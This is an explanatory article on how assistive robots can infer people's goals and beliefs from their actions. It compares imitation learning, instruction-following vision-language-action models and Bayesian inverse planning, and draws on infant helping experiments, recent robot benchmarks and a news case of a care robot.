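# How assistive robots infer human goals and beliefs from observed actions

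## What is the difference between obeying a person and inferring what the person wants?

An assistive robot does physical work for or with a person who would otherwise do it alone or could not do it at all. The term covers household robots that fetch, carry and tidy, and care robots that help older or ill people eat, wash or get about. It also covers robotic arms, often fixed to a wheelchair, that people with impaired movement steer with a joystick or similar device. It does not cover industrial arms that weld the same seam all day or voice assistants without a body. Designers have to decide how an assistive robot will determine what to do. It can repeat a skill it was taught, follow an instruction, or infer from a person's behaviour what that person is trying to do.

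A simple example shows the difference. A person stands in a narrow kitchen, with a mug four steps to the left and a plate four steps to the right. A robot could fetch either. The person says nothing and takes two steps to the left.

Suppose somebody guided the robot's arm through fetching the mug many times, and the robot learned the skill from the recordings through imitation learning, which trains a robot to reproduce demonstrated actions. A new task usually requires new demonstrations. Once started, the robot would fetch the mug even if the person were walking towards the plate. The skill contains no information about this person or what they want this morning, so somebody else has to decide when to run it. The recordings also include the demonstrator's mistakes.

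A second robot waits for an instruction. When the person says "bring me the mug", the robot brings it. It may run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Because the robot does nothing until it is told, it needs a person who is able and willing to give instructions. That is demanding for someone whose speech is impaired, or for anyone who would have to give forty small orders while cooking a meal. Following instructions exactly can also lead to a bad result. If the mug won't hold coffee because of a crack the person hasn't noticed, the robot will bring it anyway.

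The third robot infers the goal from the two steps the person took. Those steps left the person two steps from the mug and six from the plate, which would be unlikely if they wanted the plate. The robot computes that the mug is the more likely goal and fetches it or clears the way to it. Its designers have to supply more in advance: a set of goals the person might have, a model of how people pursue goals, and sensors that track the person and the objects. The robot still needs the physical skill of fetching that the first robot learned, and it uses inference to choose which skill to use and when. Its typical error is to interfere with someone who never asked for anything. For example, the person may have stepped left to shut a window. If the designers left the window off the list of goals, the robot can only choose between the mug and the plate, and it will choose the mug.

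### Goals, beliefs and degrees of confidence

A *state* describes whatever matters to the task at one moment. In the kitchen, that includes where the person stands, where the mug and the plate are, and what the robot is holding. An *action*, such as a step or a grasp, changes the state. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a desired one, here four steps to the left and a grasp. The *goal* is the state the person is acting to bring about, such as having the mug in hand. A person can usually reach a goal through several plans, and can abandon a plan while keeping the goal.

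A *belief* is what the person takes to be true of the world, and it may be false. If somebody moved the mug to a cupboard on the right an hour ago, a person who wants the mug but does not know this will still walk left. A robot that tracks the mug's real position and ignores the person's belief will wrongly conclude that the person does not want the mug. *Unwilling or unable*, a study of how dogs react to human intentions, adopts the definition of an *intention* as an action plan to achieve a certain outcome, the goal. The person in the kitchen could also describe a plan for getting the plate, but intends only the plan now under way. *Theory of mind* is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing goals, beliefs and other mental states to people. The word "theory" fits because an observer sees only actions, such as two steps to the left, and must infer the goal.

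A robot can hold a supposition more or less strongly, and three terms from probability theory describe how evidence should change its strength. The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence. With no reason to favour either object, the robot should give the mug and the plate a probability of one half each, but if the person has made coffee at this hour every day for a month, the mug should start higher. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Two steps to the left are very probable if the person wants the mug and not very probable if the person wants the plate, though people do step aside, turn back and change their minds. The *posterior* is the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence, which the robot finds by multiplying each prior by its likelihood and comparing the results.

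The likelihood and the posterior are easy to confuse, and a robot that confuses them can misread what a person wants. A person who wants the mug will almost certainly step left, but people who want to shut the window step left too, so seeing someone step left doesn't make it almost certain that they want the mug.

### Children who help without being asked

Children make inferences of this kind before they can talk properly. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested 24 infants aged 18 months in ten situations with a man they had only just met. He had four types of problem. Sometimes an object was out of reach, as when he dropped a marker and stretched for it without success. Sometimes an obstacle stopped him, as when he tried to put magazines into a cabinet and bumped into its closed doors. Sometimes his action had the wrong result,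 as when a book slipped off the stack he was building. And sometimes he used the wrong means, as when he dropped a spoon through a hole in a box and tried to reach it through the hole, unaware of a flap on the side.

Each task had a control version, in which the man threw the marker on the floor on purpose, for example, or bumped into the cabinet doors while trying to lift the magazines on top of the cabinet. The controls were necessary because a child who merely likes handing over markers or opening doors would do so in both versions. Each infant saw five tasks with a problem and five without, so for each task Warneken and Tomasello could compare 12 infants who saw the problem with 12 who did not.

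For the first ten seconds after the mishap, the man looked only at the object. For the next ten, he looked back and forth between the object and the child. He named the problem ("My marker!") only after that. He never asked for help, and he gave no reward or praise.

In six of the ten tasks, including at least one of each type, the infants performed the helpful action significantly more often when there was a problem than when there was none. Of the 24 infants, 22 helped at least once. They took 5.2 seconds on average, and 84% of the helping acts came within the first ten seconds, before the man had looked at the child or spoken. So in most cases the infants had no instruction to obey. In the cabinet task they didn't have much to copy either, because the man bumped into the door without showing them how to open it.

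The experiment involved only 24 infants and a single adult in a laboratory. However, later experiments found the same kind of unrequested help, at differing rates, among infants in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru, according to *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, a review of research on helping in humans and other animals.

Warneken and Tomasello also gave similar tasks to three young human-raised chimpanzees. All three reliably fetched things for a familiar keeper who was reaching for them, but none helped reliably with obstacles, wrong results or wrong means. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that an outstretched arm makes both the goal and the way to help obvious. The kitchen scene, where a person walks straight toward a mug, is similarly easy, so success there would be little evidence that a robot could help someone who is banging into a cabinet.

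### Why a failure can be more informative than a success

When someone tries to open a box and succeeds, the goal and the outcome are the same. *Unwilling or unable* points out that if an observer then opens a box, we cannot tell from that behaviour whether the observer understood the goal or only saw the result. When an attempt fails, the goal and the outcome differ.

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, studied this experimentally with forty 18-month-olds, divided into four groups of ten. He gave them five objects that his laboratory had made so that no child could already know them. One was a toy dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard at both ends. The first group watched an adult pull it apart. The second group only saw him try and fail three times, with a hand slipping off the end each time. A child who copied this adult's movements would also let a hand slip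 off the dumbbell.

The children pulled it apart. Over all five objects, those who had seen only failed attempts produced the intended act in 40 of 50 trials, against 38 of 50 for those who had seen it succeed. One control group saw no demonstration and produced the act in 12 of 50 trials. The other saw the adult handle the objects to no evident purpose and produced it in 10 of 50. The children who had seen the attempts went directly to the act, in about five seconds, rather than fumbling their way to it. Children could also simply copy, as nine of the ten who had watched the purposeless handling reproduced at least one of its arbitrary movements.

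A robot that learns to reproduce movements would learn to copy the slip. A robot that infers goals may make a different mistake with the same evidence. If its model assumes that people never make mistakes, it may wrongly conclude that someone who failed to pull the dumbbell apart did not want it apart. Tan Zhi-Xuan, who led work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on inferring goals from mistaken plans, warns of this in MIT CSAIL's report *Building machines that better understand human goals*. In the same report, her colleague Vikash Mansinghka describes the larger ambition as reverse-engineering the common sense of an 18-month-old. The report lists assistive technologies and care-taking robots among the possible uses.

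In a second experiment, Meltzoff showed sixty more children a failed attempt to pull the dumbbell apart. Half saw a person fail, and half saw a mechanical device with pincers make the same movements and slip off in the same way. Afterward, 60% of the children who had watched the person pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who had watched the device. Both groups had watched closely, and neither seemed frightened. The experiment used only one object and one rather strange device, but the result suggests that observers can't infer a goal from the path of a movement alone. They also have to assume from the start that whatever is moving has a goal, and designers build that assumption into a robot.

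### Knowing the goal and knowing how to help

Four of the ten tasks in the 2006 experiment produced no reliable difference between problem and control, even though the goal was very clear in some of them. In one, the man tried to sit down on a chair with a bottle on the seat. In *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping*, Bridgers and Gweon (2018) argue that the children knew what he wanted but were unsure how to help. Before the test, the children had had a chance to open the cabinet doors and lift the flap, but not to clear the chair. In another task the man reached for his own cap, and the children may have doubted whether they were allowed to touch it. These comparisons are speculative, as Bridgers and Gweon acknowledge, because nobody had deliberately varied the children's earlier experience.

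In one experiment, two- and three-year-olds learned that a yellow button on a toy played music and that a red button on the other side did nothing. An adult then said she wanted music, pressed a button and heard nothing. If she had pressed the yellow button, her toy was broken, and the children fetched her another. If she had pressed the red one, they turned the toy over and showed her the right side. Her goal was the same both times, but the children helped in different ways because the cause of the failure was different.

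Once the kitchen robot has inferred that the person wants the mug, it may hand the mug over, move a chair out of the way, report that the mug is in the dishwasher, or do nothing, since this person can walk four steps without assistance. Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025), in *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, describe helping as an action whose aim is to raise another's utility, either by increasing what the other gains or by reducing the effort required. By that definition, a robot helps if it saves the person three steps, but not if it arrives after the person has already picked up the mug. In these experiments, three-year-olds could identify which of two characters had shortened somebody's path, but when they helped somebody themselves, they did not reliably choose the obstacle whose removal would save the most effort.

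### When a request defeats its own purpose

Obeying and inferring differ most visibly when a person asks for the wrong thing. In *When kids know better*, Martin and Olson (2013) had an experimenter ask 3-year-olds for objects that could not do the task she was working on. The children were less likely to hand over a useless object than a working one. When her task was to throw objects in the trash, they gave her whatever she named, which suggests they did not simply prefer objects that work. Some also warned her, unprompted, when she was about to use something unsuitable.

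Children expect the same of others. Yang and Liberman (2025), in *Children's expectations of paternalistic helping*, told 3- to 12-year-olds about Alex, who asks Taylor for a particular cup without knowing that it has a hole in it. When Alex wanted to drink water, 48 of 71 children predicted that Taylor would hand over the other cup. When Alex only wanted to stop a ball from rolling away, which either cup could do, 31 of 74 predicted this, no different from chance. Children in a second study expected literal obedience from someone who does not care how things turn out. Of those told that Alex and Taylor were enemies, 75 of 120 expected Taylor to hand over the broken cup Alex had asked for.

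An obedient robot carries out the request as stated, while a robot that infers goals treats the request as evidence, usually strong evidence, of what the person is trying to achieve. It may act against the words when they conflict with that goal. Psychologists call this paternalistic helping, and the helper can be wrong about what the person wants. Someone who asks for the cracked mug, for example, may want it to hold pencils. In the experiments, the purpose was plain and the children knew about the defect, but a robot in a real kitchen will often have to guess at both.

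## How far do learned skills and instructions take a helper robot?

A robot that repeats a learned skill or carries out an instruction does not have to guess what a person wants. The person stays in charge and can usually tell whether a mistake came from the instruction or the execution. Much recent progress in household robotics has come from robots of this kind, which can now tidy kitchens absent from their training data and fold shirts with robot arms that no one had used to demonstrate folding. If this progress continues, people may be able to get most of the help they need by asking for it, so the case for inferring goals depends on what these robots still lack.

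### Learning by copying

Imitation learning begins with a person showing the robot what to do. Usually the person steers the robot's arms by remote control, which roboticists call teleoperation, while a computer records the camera images, the position of the arms and each command. The recording becomes a long list of pairs, each made up of a state and the action the demonstrator took in it. A neural network takes a state as its input and gives a probability to every possible action. Training adjusts the network so that the demonstrated actions become as probable as possible:

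$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{i} \log \pi_{\theta}(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is a recorded state, $a_i$ is the action the demonstrator took, $\theta$ is the network's adjustable numbers, and $\pi_{\theta}(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability the network gives that action in that state. The logarithm turns a product of many probabilities into a sum, which is easier to compute.

Suppose ten recordings pass through the same spot beside the counter. In nine of them the demonstrator closes the gripper on the mug's handle, and in the tenth the demonstrator misses and closes it on air. The network scores best by giving the grasp a probability of 0.9 and the miss a probability of 0.1. A robot that picks its actions with these probabilities will miss about as often as the demonstrators did. The formula doesn't treat the miss as a failure because it doesn't include what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

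Good demonstrations can also cause errors when they differ. If half the demonstrators guide the robot around the left side of a chair and half around the right, a network that averages the two routes will steer the robot into the chair. Newer networks can represent both routes and choose one.

### How small errors grow

A skilled demonstrator rarely strays far from a sensible path, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back to one. If the robot's gripper drifts two centimetres to the side, the camera image no longer quite matches anything in the training data, so the network's next action is less reliable and can push the gripper further off.

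In the worst case, a robot that strays from a familiar path gets every later move wrong. If it has a 1% chance of a wrong move at each step while on the path, it will make about 11 wrong moves on average over 50 steps, compared with 0.5 for a robot that recovers immediately. Over 100 steps, the averages rise to about 37 and 1. When errors are rare, the worst-case total grows roughly with the square of the task's length.

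Real robots do better than this because they often recover from mistakes. Designers can help by training the network on recordings in which something goes wrong and a person corrects it. They can also have the network choose a short sequence of movements at a time, so that it makes fewer separate decisions. The leading models now use both methods.

### From images and words to movement

A vision-language-action model adds an instruction to the network's input. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence built a recent example. The company started with Gemma 3, a vision-language model, which is a network that takes images and text and answers in text. Google had already trained it on large amounts of both. The version the company used has about four billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The company then attached a second network of 860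 million parameters, called the action expert, which produces the robot's movements.

The combined model takes images from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and a written prompt. The action expert starts with random numbers and refines them in five rounds into a movement plan for the next 50 time steps, or one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps, and by then the model has computed a new plan from fresh images. A five-minute task therefore takes 600 to 1,000 plans, whereas a network that chose each step separately would need to make 15,000 decisions.

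The training objective is the earlier one with more in it:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_{\theta}(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\ C_t)\right]$$

Training raises the probability of the recorded movement over the next $H$ steps, $a_{t:t+H}$, given the recent images and joint positions, $o_{t-T:t}$, and the prompt, $C_t$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ means an average over the dataset. The action expert maximises an approximation of this quantity. The data come from many types of robot in laboratories and homes, first-person videos filmed by people, and images and text from the web. They also include runs, some of them failures, in which earlier models controlled the robot.

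### Choosing the next step

An instruction such as "clean the kitchen" does not specify what to do first. SayCan, which Google researchers presented in 2022, was an early system for choosing each step. Its robot had a fixed set of skills, each with a short text description. A language model scored how well each skill would serve as the next step, and a second model estimated the chance that the robot could complete the skill from where it stood. The robot multiplied the two numbers and chose the skill with the highest product.

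Suppose a person asks a robot for coffee (the numbers here are invented). The language model gives "pick up the mug" a score of 0.5 and "go to the counter" a score of 0.3. The mug is out of reach, so the robot has only a 0.2 chance of picking it up, but it has a 0.9 chance of getting to the counter. Multiplying each score by the chance of success gives 0.10 for the mug and 0.27 for the counter, so the robot goes to the counter first.

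In newer systems, a planning model writes the next step in ordinary words instead of choosing from a fixed list of skills, and a vision-language-action model turns those words into movement. *Gemini Robotics 2* divides the work this way, between what Google DeepMind calls an embodied reasoning model and a model that controls the motors. In π0.7, the planning model has the same basic design as the model that moves the robot. A third model can also generate an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which is a more exact instruction than words.

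This is far more flexible than a menu, but π0.7 does not separately calculate the chance of success. Whatever it has learned about which steps are possible is spread through its parameters and is hard to check. Google has returned to this problem with a new test, described in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, that measures whether a planning model can judge what is physically feasible and when it should ask a person for clarification.

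### What the robots of 2026 can do

In 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that its earlier model π0.5 could do a variety of tasks in entirely new homes, though not always on the first try. The company tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row for tidying, opening furniture and cleaning up spills. π0.7 followed more of the instructions than π0.5 and π0.6 did. Ai and colleagues report that, across their experiments, success rates were often above 90% for tasks in the training data and 60 to 80% for new tasks, or for familiar tasks on a new robot. At 80%, a robot that did five such tasks a day would fail at one on average.

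The shirt-folding test is perhaps the best evidence that these models do more than replay recordings. The company had never recorded its heavy industrial arms folding laundry, but π0.7 folded a T-shirt with them in 80% of attempts, using a different grasp from the one in its training data. Ten of the company's most experienced operators tried to fold a shirt with the same arms for the first time, and succeeded at about the same rate over 30 total attempts.

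It is hard to know how new a task is to a robot trained on a large dataset. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes asking a robot running the model to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task the company had not deliberately recorded. The robot completed part of the task after a few false starts, and did much better when a person talked it through the steps. Staff later searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, and some related material in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot definitively separate new tasks from familiar ones in a dataset of this size.

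After a person had coached the robot several times, the company trained the planning model on the coach's instructions. The robot then did the job alone about as well as it had with coaching. So a person may need to give detailed instructions only while the robot is learning.

On 30 July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini Robotics 2, its first model to control a humanoid's whole body. Its success rates vary widely by task, according to company figures reported in Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The humanoid Apollo picked things up from a shelf 76.3% of the time and from the floor 45.7% of the time. With five-fingered hands, it succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, 36% of attempts to screw one in, and 32% of attempts at a task with a dustpan.

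In *Introducing Helix 02*, the American company Figure shows a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher in four minutes without human intervention. The company counted 61 separate actions in the sequence, according to Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*. If each action succeeded 99% of the time and any failure ended the run, a robot would finish such a sequence 54% of the time. At 95% per action, that would fall to about 4%. We can't tell from one successful run which rate is closer to the truth, and Figure calls its results "early", according to The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*.

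Outside teams have tested some of the same families of models, including NVIDIA's GR00T. *TAO-DA* (2026), *EATR-Stereo* (2026) and *VP-VLA* (2026) each compared its own method with them. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) examined how well π0.5 performs on simulated tasks it wasn't trained on.

| Model | Task | Trials | Success rate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | One-armed tasks on a real robot, after extra training on them | 20 per condition | 82.0% | *TAO-DA* |
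| π0.5 | The same | 20 per condition | 80.5% | *TAO-DA* |
| GR00T, three versions | A real humanoid walks to a bottle and handles it | 20 | 20–35% | *EATR-Stereo* |
| GR00T N1.6 | 24 simulated kitchen-table tasks | 50 per task | 47.6% | *VP-VLA* |
| π0.5 | Simulated tasks absent from its training | Five repeated runs | 24.0% | *Embodied Interpretability* |

The teams behind the first four rows were presenting rival methods, so they had less reason than the developers to get the best out of these models. The models are also older than π0.7, and the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but training on the task seems to matter a great deal. The two results above 80% came after the team collected 9,080 recordings on its own robot and trained both models on them. Still, π0.5 did not succeed at every familiar task in its simulated test. It took meat off a grill every time but never placed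 cups on a holder.

A new home also changes what the cameras see. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanoid Factors* that many current methods for handling objects often fail when the viewpoint differs from those in the training data. None of the outside tests in the table measures performance across unfamiliar homes, so the evidence on that still comes mainly from the developers.

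### A robot in a New Hampshire apartment

The robots that people already live with are much simpler. On 29 May 2026 the Associated Press described one in the apartment of Brenda and Brian Marquis in Durham, New Hampshire. Brian, 59, has dementia and has lived with a brain injury since a car crash in 2012. Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him. They had struggled to find enough home care, and Brenda wrote to Momotaz Begum, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire whose laboratory now operates the robot.

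The robot is a Stretch 4, a wheeled machine with a telescoping gripper, which the Californian company Hello Robot sells for nearly $30,000. The couple call it Robbie. Several times a day it rolls into the living room and asks Brian a question, such as whether he wants to exercise now, adding "Please answer yes or no." If he says yes, its screen plays an exercise video. It also reminds him to eat, drink and take his medicine. A programmed care protocol, which hangs on the couple's wall, sets out these routines. The protocol also includes prompts to wash, which the robot gives only after Brian enters the bathroom.

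Brian's location triggers the bathroom prompt, so he would presumably get the same prompt if he had gone in to fetch a towel. But a programmed rule may suit him better than an inference would. Brian told AP that he can't remember to wash his face, so a robot that inferred his goals only from his behaviour might conclude that he didn't want to. Somebody had to put the goal of washing his face into the protocol in advance. The yes-or-no question lets him refuse, and answering it takes little effort.

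With the robot's help, Brenda now goes out to buy groceries. She used to have them delivered because she was afraid to leave Brian alone for long. This is a news report about one household, so it cannot show how well the approach would work elsewhere. It does show that a robot can be useful without working out anybody's goal, as long as people who know the person can write down the routine and the routine stays much the same.

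Robots running more advanced models have also begun to do paid work, though in narrower settings. Physical Intelligence published an account by its partner Weave of robots that use π0.6 to fold laundry at a San Francisco laundromat. Everyone there knows the robot's job is to fold laundry, so it doesn't need to infer what they want.

### What skills and instructions leave out

A skill does not include its purpose. A recording of someone carrying a mug to the sink looks the same whether they meant to wash it or to fill it with water for a plant, and its label may read only "carry the mug to the sink". The missing reason matters when something changes. If the sink is full of dishes, a person who wants water can fill the mug at the bathroom tap, but a person who wants to wash the mug may have to clear the sink first. A robot with only the skill has no basis for choosing between these actions.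 Inverse reinforcement learning addresses this gap by inferring from demonstrations what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

Designers have found a partial remedy for copied mistakes. To train π0.7, people marked segments of the recordings where the robot had made an error, such as a failed grasp, and scored the quality of each recording from one to five. These labels became part of the training prompts. When the robot is at work, its prompt always specifies the highest quality and no mistakes.

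Ai and colleagues tested this on laundry. They sorted their recordings by speed and fold quality, then trained models with and without the labels on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of the recordings. The models with labels kept improving as worse recordings were added, but the extra recordings could make the models without labels perform worse.

The remedy works because people already know what the folding is for. Someone who marks a grasp as a mistake has recognised what the demonstrator was trying to do and seen that it failed. Meltzoff's 18-month-olds worked out both for themselves from three failed pulls on a dumbbell. π0.7 gets that judgement as a label, on recordings people have already reviewed. A robot that watches somebody struggle with a jar has no label marking the struggle as a failure.

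Somebody has to give the robot an instruction, and instructions usually leave things out. "Open the fridge door" does not specify how to grip the handle, which is one reason π0.7 can also accept a picture of the desired result. The picture helps the robot work out how to do a task, but it helps less when the instruction is ambiguous or omits a fact the robot needs, such as that the mug is cracked. Coaching can give a robot a lasting skill, such as using an air fryer, but it can't prepare the robot for what a cook will want next.

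### Could common sense fill the gap?

One reply is that large pretrained models already contain much of what instructions leave out. They have learned from an enormous amount of text and images, much of it about people doing ordinary things for ordinary reasons. Such a model may not need an instruction to explain that people drink from mugs, or that a leaking mug is useless for coffee. As models improve, instructions might need to include less and less detail.

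Some tests support this. Ai and colleagues asked robots to pick up "the object I would use to eat soup", among other unusual requests. π0.7 and its predecessors could all follow plain instructions, but π0.7 did much better on the unusual ones, and better still when given pictures of the desired result. The soup request requires a robot to connect an object with what people use it for, though the person still had to mention the soup.

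*Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent* (2026) tested general-purpose models on ALFRED, a collection of simulated household tasks. In goal recognition, five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored between 86% and 95% for main goals and between 66% and 81% for the smaller goals along the way. All five date from 2025, and their successors may well do better. But ALFRED's tasks come with written instructions, so high scores are weak evidence that a model could work out a goal from a person's behaviour alone. Google's new test of when to ask for clarification is more relevant, since a model with common sense should detect when an instruction doesn't make sense.

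Physical Intelligence also ran a test in which common sense and obedience conflict. Its training data contained many recordings of robots clearing tables by putting dishes in a bin for washing and rubbish in the trash. For the test, the company told the robot to do the reverse. Earlier models often ignored the instruction and sorted as in the recordings, probably out of habit rather than good sense about plates, since they had been trained only on examples of one way of sorting. π0.7 followed the instruction much more reliably. The robot earned a point for each of seven dishes and utensils it put in the trash and for each of five pieces of rubbish it put in with the dishes, but it got no credit for asking about the instruction. In a real kitchen, a person who gave that instruction would probably have misspoken, and a good helper would check before throwing away the plates.

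## How can a robot work out a goal from a few actions?

The kitchen robot saw a person take two steps to the left and inferred that the person probably wanted the mug. Designers need to quantify that probability, because the robot can reasonably start fetching the mug if it is 98% sure but perhaps should not if it is only 55% sure. They usually do this with inverse planning. An ordinary planner starts with a goal and searches for actions that would achieve it, whereas inverse planning starts with the observed actions and searches for the goal that would make them a sensible plan.

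### Two steps to the left

Bayes' rule, applied to goals, combines the prior and the likelihood:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal})\; P(\text{goal})$$

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To turn the products into probabilities that add up to 1, the robot divides each one by their total.

The prior can come from the person's habits, but the likelihood is harder to estimate. Counts of how often people stepped left in recordings of somebody fetching a mug would be useless in a kitchen with the mug on the right. Inverse planning calculates the likelihood from the general assumption that people tend to choose actions that achieve their goals without much effort. The robot can then handle a kitchen it has no recordings of, as long as it can detect where everything is.

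People don't always choose the best action. The *Boltzmann model* allows for this by making better actions more probable without making them certain:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a')\big)}$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $g$ is the goal, and $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ to someone who wants $g$. In the kitchen, that value is minus the total cost of taking the action and then following the lowest-cost route to the goal. The denominator sums over every action the person could take. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and at a very high β the person almost never makes a mistake.

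Let each step cost 1, and let the person move only left or right. Somebody who wants the mug, four steps to the left, will pay 4 in total after starting with a step left and 6 after starting with a step right. The step left is better by 2. For somebody who wants the plate, it is worse by 2. With β = 1, a person who wants the mug steps left with probability

$$\frac{e^{-4}}{e^{-4}+e^{-6}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88$$

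and a person who wants the plate does so with probability 0.12. If the two goals started with equal priors, one step left gives the mug a posterior of 0.88. A second step left multiplies in the same likelihoods again, 0.88 for the mug and 0.12 for the plate, and the mug rises to 0.98. With β = 0.5, which describes a more erratic person, the figures are 0.73 after one step and 0.88 after two.

Each step left multiplies the odds in favour of the mug by $e^{2\beta}$, which is about 7.4 at β = 1 and 2.7 at β = 0.5. Two steps left by the erratic person change the odds exactly as much as one by the more reliable person, which is why the figure 0.88 appears twice. A step back to the right divides the odds by the same factor, so stepping left and then returning leaves the odds unchanged.

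A strong prior can outweigh this evidence at first. If the person takes the plate nine mornings out of ten, the mug starts with a probability of 0.1. With β = 1, one step left raises it to 0.45 and two raise it to 0.86. More steps don't help the robot distinguish between two goals that lie in the same direction. If the robot's list also includes a window beside the mug, and all three goals have equal priors, the mug and the window each get 0.47 after one step and just under 0.50 after two.

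The calculation also assumes that the person knows where the mug is and that β suits this person. If β is too high, the robot will be too confident about the person's goal.

### Aliens in a maze

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people's guesses about others' goals follow this kind of arithmetic. The study used 99 short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze, seen from above. The 16 participants, all volunteers at MIT, were told that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked places, A, B or C. A wall stood in the way, and in some mazes it had a gap. Each animation paused partway along the path, and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was.

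Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with three versions of inverse planning. All three used the Boltzmann model and a cost for each move, but they defined a goal differently. In the fixed-goal model, an alien pursues one place until it arrives, so the model treats any detour as noise. In the changing-goal model, the alien may switch to another goal after any move. In the subgoal model, the alien may visit some other place on the way, as a person might stop at the post office on the way home. For comparison, the team added a rule of thumb that picks whichever goal the alien moved towards on its latest move, regardless of earlier moves.

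People and inverse-planning models can both use a route that an agent did not take as evidence of its goal. When the wall was solid, an alien heading for either A or B had to go around it, and people rated the two goals about equally likely until it was past the wall. When the wall had a gap, an alien that wanted B could have gone straight through. If it went around anyway, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even at a point where its latest moves fitted both goals equally well. All three inverse-planning models reproduced this pattern, but the latest-move rule did not.

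In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer stretch of each path and rated what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien make up to four complete journeys and predicted which route it would take from a new starting place. The table shows the correlation between each model and people's judgments, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Model | Guessing during the journey | Guessing in hindsight | Predicting a new route |
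|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The latest-move rule did very well in the first experiment. It needs almost no computation, and it gives the same answer as a full model on most paths because most paths, like the one in the kitchen scene, go fairly directly to one place. A designer who tested a robot only on direct paths could easily conclude that inverse planning was a waste of effort.

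No single definition of a goal matched people's judgments best in every case. The changing-goal model matched them best when an alien might have changed its mind, but it predicted new routes poorly because it treated a regular stop on the way as a series of arbitrary switches. People inferred a subgoal when the alien repeatedly made a large detour through the same spot from different starting places. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose both the definition and the goal that best explain everything they have seen. A household robot would need to do something similar, because people change their minds and run errands on the way.

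These correlations measure how closely the models agreed with the volunteers. They don't measure how often either would be right about a real person's goal, since the experimenters laid out the paths themselves. The models also started with the list of possible goals and the penalty for each move, and a robot would have to be given both or learn them.

### Letting a planner do the work

Baker and colleagues' method requires computing the value of every action in every state for every goal. This is feasible for a maze of at most 153 squares. But a kitchen with thirty objects, each in one of ten places, has $10^{30}$ arrangements, which is too many for any computer to go through.

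Planning programs explore only the states that look useful, rather than every possible state. Given a starting state, a goal and a description of what each action requires and changes, a program searches for an efficient plan. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) used these programs to recognise goals. Its test keeps a goal if at least one of the most efficient plans for it contains the observed actions in the observed order.

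In one example, six lettered blocks stand in a tower, and a person is going to rebuild it to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". An observer sees three of the moves: the person takes T off A, takes R off E, and later picks up T from the table. The shortest plan for each word takes 14 moves. A 14-move plan for "tray" can include all three observed moves, but any plan for "year" or "yeast" that includes them is longer, which leaves "tray" as the only candidate.

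The test is severe, as one unnecessary step is enough to eliminate the true goal. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced it with a probability. For each goal $G$, the planner finds the cheapest plan that fits the observations $O$ and the cheapest plan that does not. The difference between their costs gives the likelihood:

$$\Delta = \text{cost}(G, O) - \text{cost}(G, \text{not } O), \qquad P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta \Delta}}$$

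In the narrow kitchen, every route to the mug includes that first step left, so the cost of a plan without it counts as infinite and the likelihood is 1. For the plate, the lowest-cost plan has a cost of 6 with the step and 4 without it, so the likelihood is 0.12 when β = 1. The mug's posterior is then 0.89, almost the same as in the step-by-step calculation.

Plans that don't fit the observed actions can also help a robot work out the goal. Suppose a person on a grid can move forwards or sideways but not diagonally. One goal is straight ahead, and two more are ahead and off to either side. A step forward lies on a shortest route to all three. But somebody going to either side could have started with a sideways step without lengthening the route, while for somebody going straight ahead that would have meant a detour. The step forward is therefore better evidence for the goal straight ahead.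 The robot can detect this by comparing, for each goal, the shortest route that starts with the step forward and the shortest route that doesn't.

The probabilistic version can also infer the goal of a walker who takes an indirect route. In another example, a walker on a grid with six possible goals took a path that matched no shortest route to any of them. The 2009 test would have ruled out all six. The probabilistic version favoured three goals at first, then two, and settled on the right one after the eleventh step.

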